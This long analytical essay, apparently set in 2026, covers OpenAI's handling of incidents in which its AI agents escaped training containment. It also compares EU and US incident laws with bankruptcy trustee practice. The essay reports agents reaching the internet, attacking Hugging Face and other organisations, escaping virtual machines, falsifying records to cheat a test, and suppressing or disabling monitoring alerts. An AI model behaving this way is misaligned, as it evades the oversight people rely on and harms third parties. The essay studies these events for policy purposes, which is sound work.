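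The pause was a real sacrifice for OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that OpenAI put the compute overhead of its expanded monitoring at 20%. Its closest rival, Anthropic, had argued days earlier that Anthropic's own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. A company interested only in speed would probably not have paused. However, OpenAI had written the policy that called for the pause and judged for itself whether Astra met the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the policy at the time. Most of the policy dated from 2023, so there may have been good reasons to rewrite it, but the next pause would depend on a rule that OpenAI had not yet written.

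On September 20, less than four weeks after the plan of action came out, another agent got onto the public internet. It was doing a search task in training and was supposed to work from a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that it reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network restrictions. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) gives the timing of the response, which can be compared with what OpenAI promised in August.

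| The August plan | What happened on September 20 |
|---|---|
| Keep high-risk work off the internet | An agent that OpenAI meant to keep offline reached it |
| Alert staff within 30 minutes | Monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes |
| Pause the work if staff can't dismiss the alert in another 30 minutes | The run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert |
| Develop tools to stop runs quickly, including when staff don't respond | An automatic shutdown system was in place, but it failed |

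Monitoring had clearly improved. OpenAI noticed this escape within minutes, whereas in July it had taken a week to discover that its agents had attacked another company. But containment had failed again, and stopping the agent took far too long. OpenAI had described parts of the August plan as unfinished, but that raises the question of why it was training such capable models before those parts were ready. OpenAI admitted that its safety case, its argument that the work was safe, had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet. After July, that assumption needed testing most.

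This time OpenAI stopped the run and then paused training, evaluation and most other work with tools for all its most capable models. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed the fix and tested the system further. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the end of the pause to October 1. On October 23, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company built an offline training environment and had its strongest models attack it. Their discoveries included ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks.

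Attacking your own defences is a sensible way to find their weaknesses, and OpenAI may have been better equipped to do it than anyone else, because few outsiders have models as good as its own. The restart is more open to question, because training had been running again for three weeks by the time the public could read about these tests. If a regulator had held a veto, OpenAI would have had to produce the evidence before restarting, though it could still have designed and run the tests itself.

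### The dismissed researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, links the dismissals to the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak says OpenAI told him it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job, and that the company gave him no further details.

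Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three researchers' public letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The letter argues that the company's statements about the dismissals have made other staff afraid to speak freely, and urges OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside monitors.

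OpenAI says an investigation found that the researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. It denies that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it also says it has not abandoned its safety commitments. It has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled.

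Either account could be true, or both could be partly true. An AI company has good reason to protect its secrets, particularly from people who might steal its models, and safety researchers aren't entitled to ignore the rules. But a company can also apply a vague rule more strictly to people who have been inconvenient. An outsider can't judge without knowing what the researchers shared and whether colleagues who shared similar things kept their jobs.

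METR's researchers had relied on OpenAI staff to explain the data and point out what they were missing. An employee who reads that a colleague lost his job over dealings with METR may well say less in the next inquiry, even if he misunderstands the reason. The company that leads its own remediation also employs the main witnesses, and it writes and enforces the rules on what they may tell an investigator. A neutral person could have decided whether the three had broken those rules without taking over any of the technical work.

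### The November safeguards and assessors

OpenAI set out its revised safeguards on November 18. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If this works, it fixes the most alarming failure of September. The company also requires safety cases, and reviews each model before staff can use it and again before release. Monitoring covers all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

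These are considerable changes for four months' work, and some go beyond the August plan. OpenAI made them without waiting for a court or a new law. It is much harder to tell whether they are enough. The August plan was also detailed, and OpenAI explained convincingly how it would have prevented the previous incident, but in September an agent got out through a gap the plan hadn't closed.

Two days before, OpenAI had announced that staff from four outside organisations would become embedded assessors, with access to some internal models and training processes. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the programme was much narrower than that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said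 only two of the organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages.

Apollo Research, one of the four, says its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It adds that no standards yet exist for such programmes and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

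Some restrictions make sense, since an outsider with unrestricted access to the company's systems is also a security risk. The rule about employees is harder to defend. Suppose an engineer thinks the company resumed training too early in October. She can raise it with her managers, who made the decision, or with an assessor who must first tell the company that she called. So soon after the dismissals, she might do neither. Access to internal messages would help assessors find out who knew about the message board in May and June, since the records are probably in emails and chats that access to the models would not reveal.

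### One case without a comparison

Nobody knows whether an outside receiver would have done better than OpenAI, because none was put in charge. A receiver might have kept training off for longer and prevented the September escape. It might also have missed the same gap in the network and taken months to find what OpenAI's engineers found in weeks. The two restarts followed by new escapes, in July and September, suggest that OpenAI trusted its repairs too quickly. But two restarts are not enough to show that its financial stake was the reason, since engineers with no financial interest also overestimate their own fixes.

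Counting incidents doesn't settle whether remediation is working either, because better monitoring finds more of them. A developer whose remediation is going well may for a time have more incidents to report than one that isn't looking. The May escapes came to light largely because OpenAI went back through its records after July, and its history would look better if it had searched less thoroughly.

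The case probably also overstates how open a developer will be. Hugging Face had announced the break-in before OpenAI knew it was responsible, had reported it to the police and already had the name of OpenAI's server, so OpenAI could not have kept its part secret for long. The September escape is better evidence of candour, because OpenAI published a report within about a week even though the agent had only reached a chatbot. But reporters and politicians were watching the company closely by then. Agents had also reached the internet without permission in May, before this scrutiny, and the public didn't hear the details until August. The leaders who needed to know about the message board hadn't been told by July, so this may have been poor communication more than secrecy, and even an honest developer can't report what its agents are doing if it doesn't understand it.

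## Who does AI law put in charge after an incident?

OpenAI kept control of its remediation in 2026 partly because no AI law gave control to anyone else. The AI laws that now apply to frontier developers in Europe and a few American states mostly require them to report serious incidents. The European Commission can also demand a fix, but the developer would still carry it out. State attorneys general who wanted more from OpenAI have turned to much older laws against nuisances and unfair business practices, which could in principle put an outsider in charge.

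### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for AI systems with particular uses and another for general-purpose models. The first set places its heaviest duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as systems that screen job applicants or help run an electricity grid. A provider is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name.

Article 20 requires a provider to immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall its high-risk system if it has reason to think the system breaks the rules. If the system also endangers people's health, safety or rights, the provider must investigate the causes at once and tell the authorities.

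Article 73 of the EU AI Act gives the first investigation of a serious incident to the provider, the company whose product failed. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider normally has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, but only 10 if someone has died and two if critical infrastructure is involved. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem.

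Under the Act, a provider investigating an incident may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has told the authorities. This rule sensibly protects evidence, and it needn't delay containment much, because the provider can send a short notice first and a full report later.

Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a national authority that finds a dangerous system breaking the rules must require the company to fix, withdraw or recall it by a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the company doesn't, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country. The authority sets the required result and the deadline, and the company decides how to achieve it.

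Fifteen working days may be enough to fix an ordinary software fault, but METR thought that investigating the behaviour of OpenAI's agents could alone take weeks or months. A company that needed that long would probably have to withdraw its system in the meantime and satisfy the authority before bringing it back, so Article 79 would give the authority something like a veto over restart.

Most of this has yet to take effect. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, explains that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Until then, the reporting duty in Article 73 applies to very little.

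The rules for general-purpose models matter more to frontier developers and are already in force. Article 55 covers models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to do large-scale harm in the EU. Their developers must track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice, as OpenAI has, are also expected to analyze the root cause and to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days.

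The Commission doesn't have to accept that analysis. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model and its source code. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission request that the developer reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

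The Commission could begin using these powers on August 2, 2026, twelve days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach. Even if the Commission could have used them sooner, they might not have covered the breach. The Act exempts research, testing and development that happen before a model goes on the market, and most of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model. The Commission might argue that a test is no longer just research once the agents are loose on the internet, and the exemption does exclude testing in real-world conditions. But lawmakers wrote that exclusion with planned trials in mind, so the argument could go either way.

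Withdrawal and recall also assume that someone outside the company is using the model. When a company is the only user of a dangerous model, the useful orders are to stop running it, isolate it or change how the company tests it. The Commission would have to base those orders on its power to request that a developer reduce a systemic risk.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

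The law counts four things as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

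A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

The Hugging Face breach appears to fall below this threshold. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face's losses were presumably far below $1 billion. The fourth category comes closest, because the agents falsified some records and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke deception of its own staff. The state would still have had to show that the deception revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and an attack aimed at cheating on a test is weak evidence of that.

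A later discovery fits the fourth category better. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) mentions OpenAI's October report that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Agents that can do this could hide almost anything else. Whether the law required a report would depend on how the agents did it and how much danger it created.

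Even a reportable incident wouldn't have brought in much outside help. The developer must report the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it arose from the company's internal use of a model. It doesn't have to explain the cause or propose a repair, and the Office of Emergency Services can't order one. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a developer fails to report, makes false statements about its handling of catastrophic risk, or doesn't follow its own published safety framework.

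New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), in the payments-industry publication The Paypers, the law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law omits that clause, which could have kept a badly repaired model from returning to the market too early.

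| Law | What the developer must report | Deadline | Who investigates | Can officials order a repair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days, or less for deaths and critical infrastructure | The developer first, then the national authority if it chooses | Yes, or a withdrawal or recall |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | Without undue delay | The developer; the Commission can evaluate the model | Yes, through a request backed by fines |
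| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The developer, in practice | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | The developer, in practice | No |

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and broadly follows the other two states. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), identifies it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor might notice that a repair from the previous year had lapsed, but after an incident in February, the company could finish its remediation and restart long before the next audit.

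Shorter deadlines would have made little difference in July 2026, because OpenAI told the public within a day of linking its agents to the breach, sooner than any of these laws would have required. A report would have been useful in May, when agents first reached the internet without permission, but none of the state laws requires a developer to report a near miss like that. A legal duty to report it might also have forced OpenAI to pass the news from the team that noticed it to the leaders who needed to know, since somebody would have had to sign the report.

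At the federal level, the FRONTIER Act, a bill that includes emergency powers, has not become law.

### The attorneys general

Without waiting for new AI laws, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen other state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman on August 3. They asked OpenAI to stop all internal evaluations that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking, and not to resume them until it had shown that it could conduct such tests "in a controlled and responsible way".

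The attorneys general were requesting a veto over restart. The request was fairly modest, since they didn't offer to design the safeguards or ask for an outsider to run the tests. But they couldn't enforce it without going to court. They also didn't explain what evidence would satisfy them, who would judge it, or what would happen if fifteen offices disagreed.

Their other two demands had more legal force. They listed eleven categories of records for OpenAI to preserve, including material on earlier intrusions, the notes that agents left for one another, and staff requests for more safeguards. If OpenAI destroyed these records, a court could penalise it in a later lawsuit. A demand like this takes little effort and protects evidence while the developer leads the technical work. It also covered records from well beyond the dates in July that the METR and Redwood researchers examined.

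The attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI not punish staff for protected whistleblowing or for reporting unlawful or harmful activity. Two months later OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers. It says they broke its rules on sensitive information, so the demand may not cover their dismissals. If the researchers dispute this in court, a judge could examine OpenAI's reasons.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced the state's own investigation around the start of September and served a subpoena at the end of that month (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence, which METR's researchers had no power to issue.

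The California Attorney General apparently got less information from OpenAI than METR and Redwood, which had read about 1,300 transcripts by invitation. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI responded with publicly available information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

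OpenAI disputes that it was uncooperative. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes its statement that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to do so. The company may also have had legitimate reasons to withhold some records, such as legal privilege or the risk of exposing security weaknesses.

A company has reason to be more guarded with Bonta than with METR, because Bonta can sue. Anything OpenAI gave him could become evidence against it, and he did sue within seven weeks of the subpoena. The subpoena doesn't seem to have overcome OpenAI's reluctance to share information, at least not quickly.

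### California's lawsuit

Bonta filed the suit on November 16, the day OpenAI announced its programme for embedded assessors. He alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it misled the public about its safeguards. The suit names both the company and the nonprofit that controls it.

California says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, lists other targets in the complaint, including the RubyGems software repository, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. OpenAI has also warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems. The state says that in some cases agents reached employees' names, birth dates and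 addresses.

These figures make it harder to treat the Hugging Face breach as a freak event. They don't show that OpenAI's remediation was failing, because some of the incidents may have happened earlier and been discovered only when OpenAI searched its records. Settling this would require the date and severity of each incident, the kind of detail the state says OpenAI refused to provide.

The state also slightly overstates OpenAI's ignorance. According to the state, OpenAI claims it realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. But OpenAI's technical report describes an earlier alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems.

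OpenAI's main public reply is that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major lab has identified. OpenAI has a point, since four nonprofits brought a case under the same state law in the same month against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents involving other developers' agents, including a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. A court order binding all five companies would also avoid slowing one developer while its rivals carried on. However, similar problems at other labs don't rebut the allegation that OpenAI withheld information.

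According to Stanciuc, the state wants an injunction, an order to stop the harm, the surrender of profits, and fines of $2,500 per violation. Smalley adds the return of money that people and organisations lost. The total fines would depend heavily on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the total would be $200,000 for each defendant. If the court instead counted each person misled by OpenAI's safety claims, a million people would bring it to $2.5 billion.

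An injunction matters more for remediation because it could require OpenAI to change how it tests models. But by Arlen and Kahan's reasoning, the state's central accusation, that OpenAI's culture puts growth ahead of safety, supports fines better than imposed reforms, because such a culture usually benefits shareholders as well as managers. The state would have a stronger case for reforms if it argued that no fine OpenAI could pay would match the harm at stake. That argument is plausible for a model that can break into computer systems on its own.

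Florida has targeted the managers more directly. Its Attorney General filed a suit in June, before the breach, that seeks to hold Altman personally liable for harm from ChatGPT. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight state suits, which, like Florida's case, don't centre on escaped agents. Six of the eight states had signed the August letter, so largely the same officials are now pressing OpenAI both by letter and in court.

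Neither Boone nor Smalley mentions a monitor or a receiver among California's requests. But the state's request for "other equitable relief" is broad enough to cover a monitor, and the Unfair Competition Law expressly allows a court to appoint a receiver if necessary to stop an unfair practice. California courts have also used receivers in nuisance cases. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a case about lead paint in old houses, an appeal court upheld the use of a receiver to manage a clean-up fund that former paint makers had to pay for. That receiver would have managed money and house repairs, which is very different from running an AI laboratory, but the responsible companies paid for the clean-up and did not lead it.

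### The promises OpenAI made in 2025

California and Delaware had some influence over OpenAI before the breach. In October 2025 the company reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, still controlled by its nonprofit. Because the two states' attorneys general supervise charities, they could have challenged this in court, but they agreed not to in return for written promises about safety and governance.

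Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, describes California's agreement as binding and says it required a committee to review the safety and security of each model. Under the agreements, this committee, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. When the company's directors decide safety questions, they must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits.

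On paper, this committee has more control over a repair than any official has under the state AI laws. It can demand safeguards without proving a violation or waiting for a judge. But its members depend largely on the company for information, and they are unlikely to learn of a warning in time if the executives responsible for incident response haven't heard about it, as happened in July.

The committee's power to halt a release also applies only late in a model's development. The models that did most of the damage in July and September were still in training or testing, and no customer was waiting for them. The committee's power to require safeguards might extend to that work, but releases are the only thing the agreements say it can halt. If it tried to halt training, the company's managers could dispute its authority, and the dispute would take time.

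The attorneys general can ask questions, hold OpenAI to its promises and, if necessary, sue, but they can't give the committee orders. California law also lets the state's attorney general ask a court to correct a breach of a charity's duties. Bonta's November suit names the nonprofit, but its title page cites the nuisance and unfair competition laws, so he appears to be keeping a charity claim in reserve. That claim may prove more powerful because it would concern who controls OpenAI and for what purpose, while the present suit concerns particular practices.

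### Nobody to manage the repair

None of the four AI laws provides for someone other than the developer to manage remediation, or for a monitor to follow it until it ends. The Commission can appoint experts to evaluate a model and report on it, and Illinois's auditors examine a company on a schedule. Neither the experts nor the auditors can tell an engineer to change a network rule or keep a training run switched off.

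The AI Act offers a possible way to appoint a monitor with the developer's consent. Under Article 93, a developer can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding. The Commission has a similar power in competition cases, where companies' commitments often include a trustee who checks compliance. A frontier developer could offer the same, and might prefer it to a restriction on its model. But the developer would have to agree, and it may not feel much pressure to do so until the Commission has used its powers against someone.

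A state would have to take an unwilling developer to court, and courts are slow. OpenAI introduced its November safeguards four months after the breach. California sued only at the end of that period, and a case like this can take years to reach trial. A judge can issue a temporary order much sooner, but would first need evidence that the present safeguards are inadequate, and OpenAI holds most of that evidence.

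## Do bankrupt companies do better under their own managers or under a trustee?

Unlike AI law, bankruptcy law has long had a procedure for putting an outsider in charge. The managers of a bankrupt company usually know the business best, but often they were also running it when it failed. Some have taken money they shouldn't have, and many would like to keep their jobs at a company that ought to close. The United States at first routinely replaced the managers of large bankrupt companies, and later left them in charge unless someone could show a good reason to replace them.

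### From Chapter X to Chapter 11

The Chandler Act of 1938 gave companies two main ways to reorganise their debts. Under Chapter X, which Congress meant for larger companies, the court had to appoint an independent trustee if the company owed $250,000 or more. The trustee took control from the managers, investigated the failure and prepared a plan for paying creditors. Chapter XI was mainly for small businesses, whose managers stayed in control while they renegotiated the debts.

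Managers generally preferred Chapter XI, and many at large companies filed under it. The Securities and Exchange Commission could ask a court to move a case to Chapter X, but the Supreme Court declined to set a rule based on company size, so the two sides had to argue over each case. An AI law that automatically replaced a developer's managers after a serious incident might have the same trouble, because the developer would have a strong reason to argue that the incident was not serious.

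In 1978 Congress merged the two procedures into Chapter 11 and made it normal for a bankrupt company's managers to keep running it, an arrangement called "debtor in possession". One argument for the change was that managers who expect to keep their jobs will file sooner, while there is still something to save.

A court can still replace a bankrupt company's managers with a trustee. If someone with a stake in the case asks for a trustee, *11 U.S.C. § 1104* requires the court to appoint one for "fraud, dishonesty, incompetence, or gross mismanagement" by the current managers, or when doing so would serve the interests of creditors, shareholders and others with a claim on the company. The company's size is not a reason to appoint one. Trustees are still "a rarity" in Chapter 11, according to Justia's *Appointment or Election of a Case Trustee in Chapter 11*.

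The U.S. Trustee, who despite the name is a Justice Department official and doesn't run companies, must ask the court to appoint a trustee on reasonable suspicion that the company's current leaders took part in fraud or other crimes in managing it. According to the law firm Patterson Belknap's *A Primer on Chapter 11 Trustees & Examiners*, the duty also covers suspicion of the board members who chose the chief executive. Suspected board members therefore can't avoid the rule just by hiring a reputable chief executive.

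The first ground for appointing a trustee is the managers' conduct, and the size of the failure hardly matters. If AI law copied this rule, a developer could do enormous damage and keep control as long as its managers had been honest and reasonably competent. A much smaller incident that they had covered up would be a better reason to replace them.

### The managers often leave anyway

The people who ran a large American company into trouble often don't go on running it in bankruptcy, though the term "debtor in possession" suggests they do. The economist Stuart Gilson followed senior managers who were in place two years before their companies filed. According to *Control Benefits and CEO Discipline in Automatic Bankruptcy Auctions* (Eckbo and Thorburn, 2003), he found that 45% were still there at the filing and 29% two years after it.

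Later studies of chief executives found even more turnover. Ayotte and Morrison, in *Creditor Control and Conflict in Chapter 11*, found that 70% of chief executives at large companies that filed in 2001 had lost their jobs in the two years before filing. Eckbo, Thorburn and Wang (2012), in *How costly is corporate bankruptcy for top executives?*, followed 342 large public companies that filed between 1996 and 2007. Two years after filing, 81% of the chief executives were gone.

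A bankrupt company's managers, whether they stayed on or were newly appointed, may not have much freedom. The company usually needs to borrow to keep operating, and Ayotte and Morrison describe lenders who set conditions as detailed as line-by-line budgets. *The Rise of The Sponsor-in-Possession and Implications for Sponsor (Mis)Behavior* argues that power has since shifted in many cases to the private-equity firms that own the companies.

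The American record is weaker evidence than it seems about the effects of leaving a failed company's leaders alone. In many of these cases, the company kept formal control but had a new chief executive and lenders watching its spending. That is closer to working under a monitor than to what OpenAI did in 2026.

### Did the companies that kept their managers do worse?

*Postbankruptcy Performance and Management Turnover* (Hotchkiss, 1995) provides the best-known evidence against keeping the old managers. It followed 197 public companies that had come out of Chapter 11. More than 40% kept making operating losses over the next three years, and 32% went bankrupt again or had to restructure their debts privately. Companies performed markedly worse when their pre-bankruptcy managers had stayed involved in the restructuring.

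The old managers may well have been the problem, but they may also have been left with the worst companies. Capable outsiders can choose where to work and may avoid a company with no future, and creditors may not bother to replace the managers of a company with little left to recover. In either case, the old managers would look bad even if they were as good as anyone else. The study also covers only companies that survived bankruptcy, so it can't show whether new managers closed down more businesses than old ones would have.

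Some evidence also favors the managers. Researchers found that managers of companies heading for Chapter 11 had made much the same decisions as managers of similar companies. Share prices didn't rise when the troubled companies replaced their managers, so investors apparently didn't expect much from the change. In *Is Chapter 11 costly?*, Kalay and Singhal studied 459 companies that filed between 1991 and 1998 and found that their operating performance improved significantly during bankruptcy.

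That needn't contradict the earlier result, since a company can improve and still lose money. Creditors may also have become better at supervising managers between the two periods. In *Testimony Before the ABI Chapter 11 Reform Commission*, Hotchkiss (2012) credits active investors with much of the improvement she saw in some companies. These investors bought a troubled company's debt, then joined its board or management, or ended up owning it. Companies where they did this performed better after bankruptcy.

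She also cites a study of about 3,500 cases in which companies broke the financial conditions of their loans. Lenders then gained more say, companies replaced their chief executives more often, and performance improved. She said this at a loan-industry conference, where the audience would have liked the conclusion, and investors may be good at picking companies that were going to recover. Still, the research suggests that someone with money at stake and the power to withhold more of it can change how a company behaves without taking it over.

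Trustees are rare, so few of the new managers in any of these studies would have been trustees. The studies are therefore better evidence on whether to change the chief executive than on whether a court should choose the replacement.

### When everybody loses control

Sweden comes closer to a test of that. When a Swedish company went bankrupt in the period Eckbo and Thorburn studied, its chief executive's employment ended automatically. A court-appointed trustee then auctioned the company, either as a working business or in pieces. The process took two months on average.

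Eckbo and Thorburn examined 263 companies that filed for bankruptcy between 1988 and 1991. Buyers bought 200 of them as working businesses, 60 were sold in pieces, and the outcome of three was unclear. Creditors recovered an average of 35% of what the companies owed. The businesses that carried on typically performed about as well as their competitors, and Eckbo and Thorburn contrast this with the performance of the American companies in the 1995 study.

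The Swedish trustee's job was to sell the company, not reform it, so this result is weaker evidence for outside control than it looks. The buyer decided how to repair the company. Until the sale, the trustee normally hired a consultant or kept the old chief executive to oversee operations. Buyers rehired the chief executive in 86 of the 170 working businesses for which the outcome is known.

Most of those 86 were at companies that the old owners had bought back. The rehiring rate at such companies was 70%, against 12% at companies bought by outsiders. Some of these chief executives were the old owners and in effect rehired themselves. Outside buyers evidently thought that a new leader was usually worth the loss of knowledge, or that they could get it from the remaining staff.

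The companies were also very different from a frontier developer. They were private and averaged 43 employees, and nothing suggests that a newcomer would have found their machinery hard to understand. The study left out 59 companies because of tax-fraud charges, although an independent trustee might matter most in such cases. It also has later accounts for only 158 of the 200 businesses sold whole.

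Selling a developer after an accident would be a strange remedy, since the buyer might have the same reasons to hurry. Quick bankruptcy auctions don't seem to lower the sale price much, though. Eckbo and Thorburn (2008), in *Automatic bankruptcy auctions and fire-sales*, found signs of discounts when companies were sold in pieces but not when a buyer took the whole business.

### How the threat of dismissal affects managers

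Some economists worried that the Swedish rule would make managers reckless before bankruptcy, because managers who are about to lose their jobs anyway may as well bet the company on a long shot. Eckbo and Thorburn argue that managers will be cautious if they have a fair chance of getting their jobs back.

A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose a manager can choose between a safe plan and a risky one, with these chances.

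| Outcome | Safe plan | Risky plan |
|---|---|---|
| The company avoids bankruptcy | 20% | 30% |
| It goes bankrupt and a buyer keeps it running | 60% | 30% |
| It goes bankrupt and closes | 20% | 40% |

If buyers never rehire managers, the manager keeps her job 20% of the time with the safe plan and 30% with the risky one, so she chooses the risky plan. If buyers rehire half of them, she keeps it 50% of the time with the safe plan (20% plus half of the 60% chance of a sale) and 45% with the risky one, so she chooses the safe plan. She does better with the safe plan once buyers rehire more than one in three managers. Pay and shareholdings complicate this in the full model.

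The evidence for the theory is indirect, because Eckbo and Thorburn couldn't see which plans managers had turned down. But the theory suggests how to design the threat of a takeover when a developer leads its own remediation. If a takeover meant certain and permanent dismissal, managers who were close to one might rush out a new model in the hope of recovering first. They would have more reason to cooperate if those who had kept good records and stopped work promptly could expect to return.

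### Why trustees look worse than they are

American courts appoint trustees mostly when a company's managers are dishonest or incompetent, so trustees start with the worst companies. This makes it unfair to judge trustees by comparing companies that had them with companies that didn't.

Suppose 100 companies go bankrupt, and at every one a trustee would get creditors 5 cents more on the dollar than the managers would. At 80 companies the managers are honest, and creditors would get 60 cents under the managers and 65 under a trustee. At the other 20 the managers have looted the company, and the figures are 20 and 25. Courts appoint trustees at 15 of the looted companies and 5 of the honestly run ones.

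| | Managers stay | Trustee takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Honest managers | 75 companies, 60 cents | 5 companies, 65 cents |
| Looted companies | 5 companies, 20 cents | 15 companies, 25 cents |
| Average recovery | 57.5 cents | 35 cents |

Trustees add 5 cents on the dollar to what creditors recover, but a comparison of averages would suggest that they reduce it by 22.5 cents. Comparing companies of the same size with the same debts might not do much to correct this, because a looted company's records can look like an honest company's until somebody investigates.

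A court appointed a trustee for Eastern Air Lines in 1990, after the airline had lost more than $1.2 billion since filing for bankruptcy, according to LexPlug's case summary of *In re Ionosphere Clubs, Inc.* The judge found that management had been incompetent and had repeatedly missed its own forecasts. Eastern stopped flying nine months after the appointment. A simple table of outcomes would count the shutdown against the trustee, though the old managers might have closed the airline sooner.

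Comparisons with Chapter 7, under which a trustee sells off a bankrupt company's property, have the same problem. Unsecured creditors, whose loans aren't backed by particular property, rarely get anything in Chapter 7, while in Chapter 11 they recover roughly a third to a half of their claims. Differences in company size and debt don't seem to explain the gap. But companies often end up in Chapter 7 because nobody thinks the business is worth saving, and researchers can't easily measure that.

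Other countries don't provide a clean comparison either. German courts normally appoint an administrator, but can leave managers in charge under supervision if they don't expect this to harm creditors. The bias there probably runs the other way, in the managers' favor, because they keep the more promising cases. India's 2016 insolvency code suspends the board and puts a licensed professional in charge, who answers largely to the creditors. This happens to most companies that enter the process, so few similar companies stay under their own managers for comparison. Comparing India before and after 2016 would mix the effect of the professionals with the effects of the code's other changes, such as new deadlines. India also bars many defaulting owners from buying their companies back, which removes the prospect that may have kept Swedish managers cautious.

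A better study might use the random assignment of cases to judges in many courts. If some judges appoint trustees more readily than others, similar companies will end up under different leaders by chance. But trustees are so rare in Chapter 11 that collecting enough cases would take a long time.

### Outsiders chosen by the company

A company that wants to avoid a trustee can appoint outsiders itself. As the shoe retailer Nine West neared bankruptcy, its creditors were likely to claim that its private-equity owner had taken more than $1 billion from the company. The board had a conflict of interest, so it appointed two bankruptcy experts as independent directors and gave them control of the claims. They blocked the creditors from suing and eventually settled for about $100 million.

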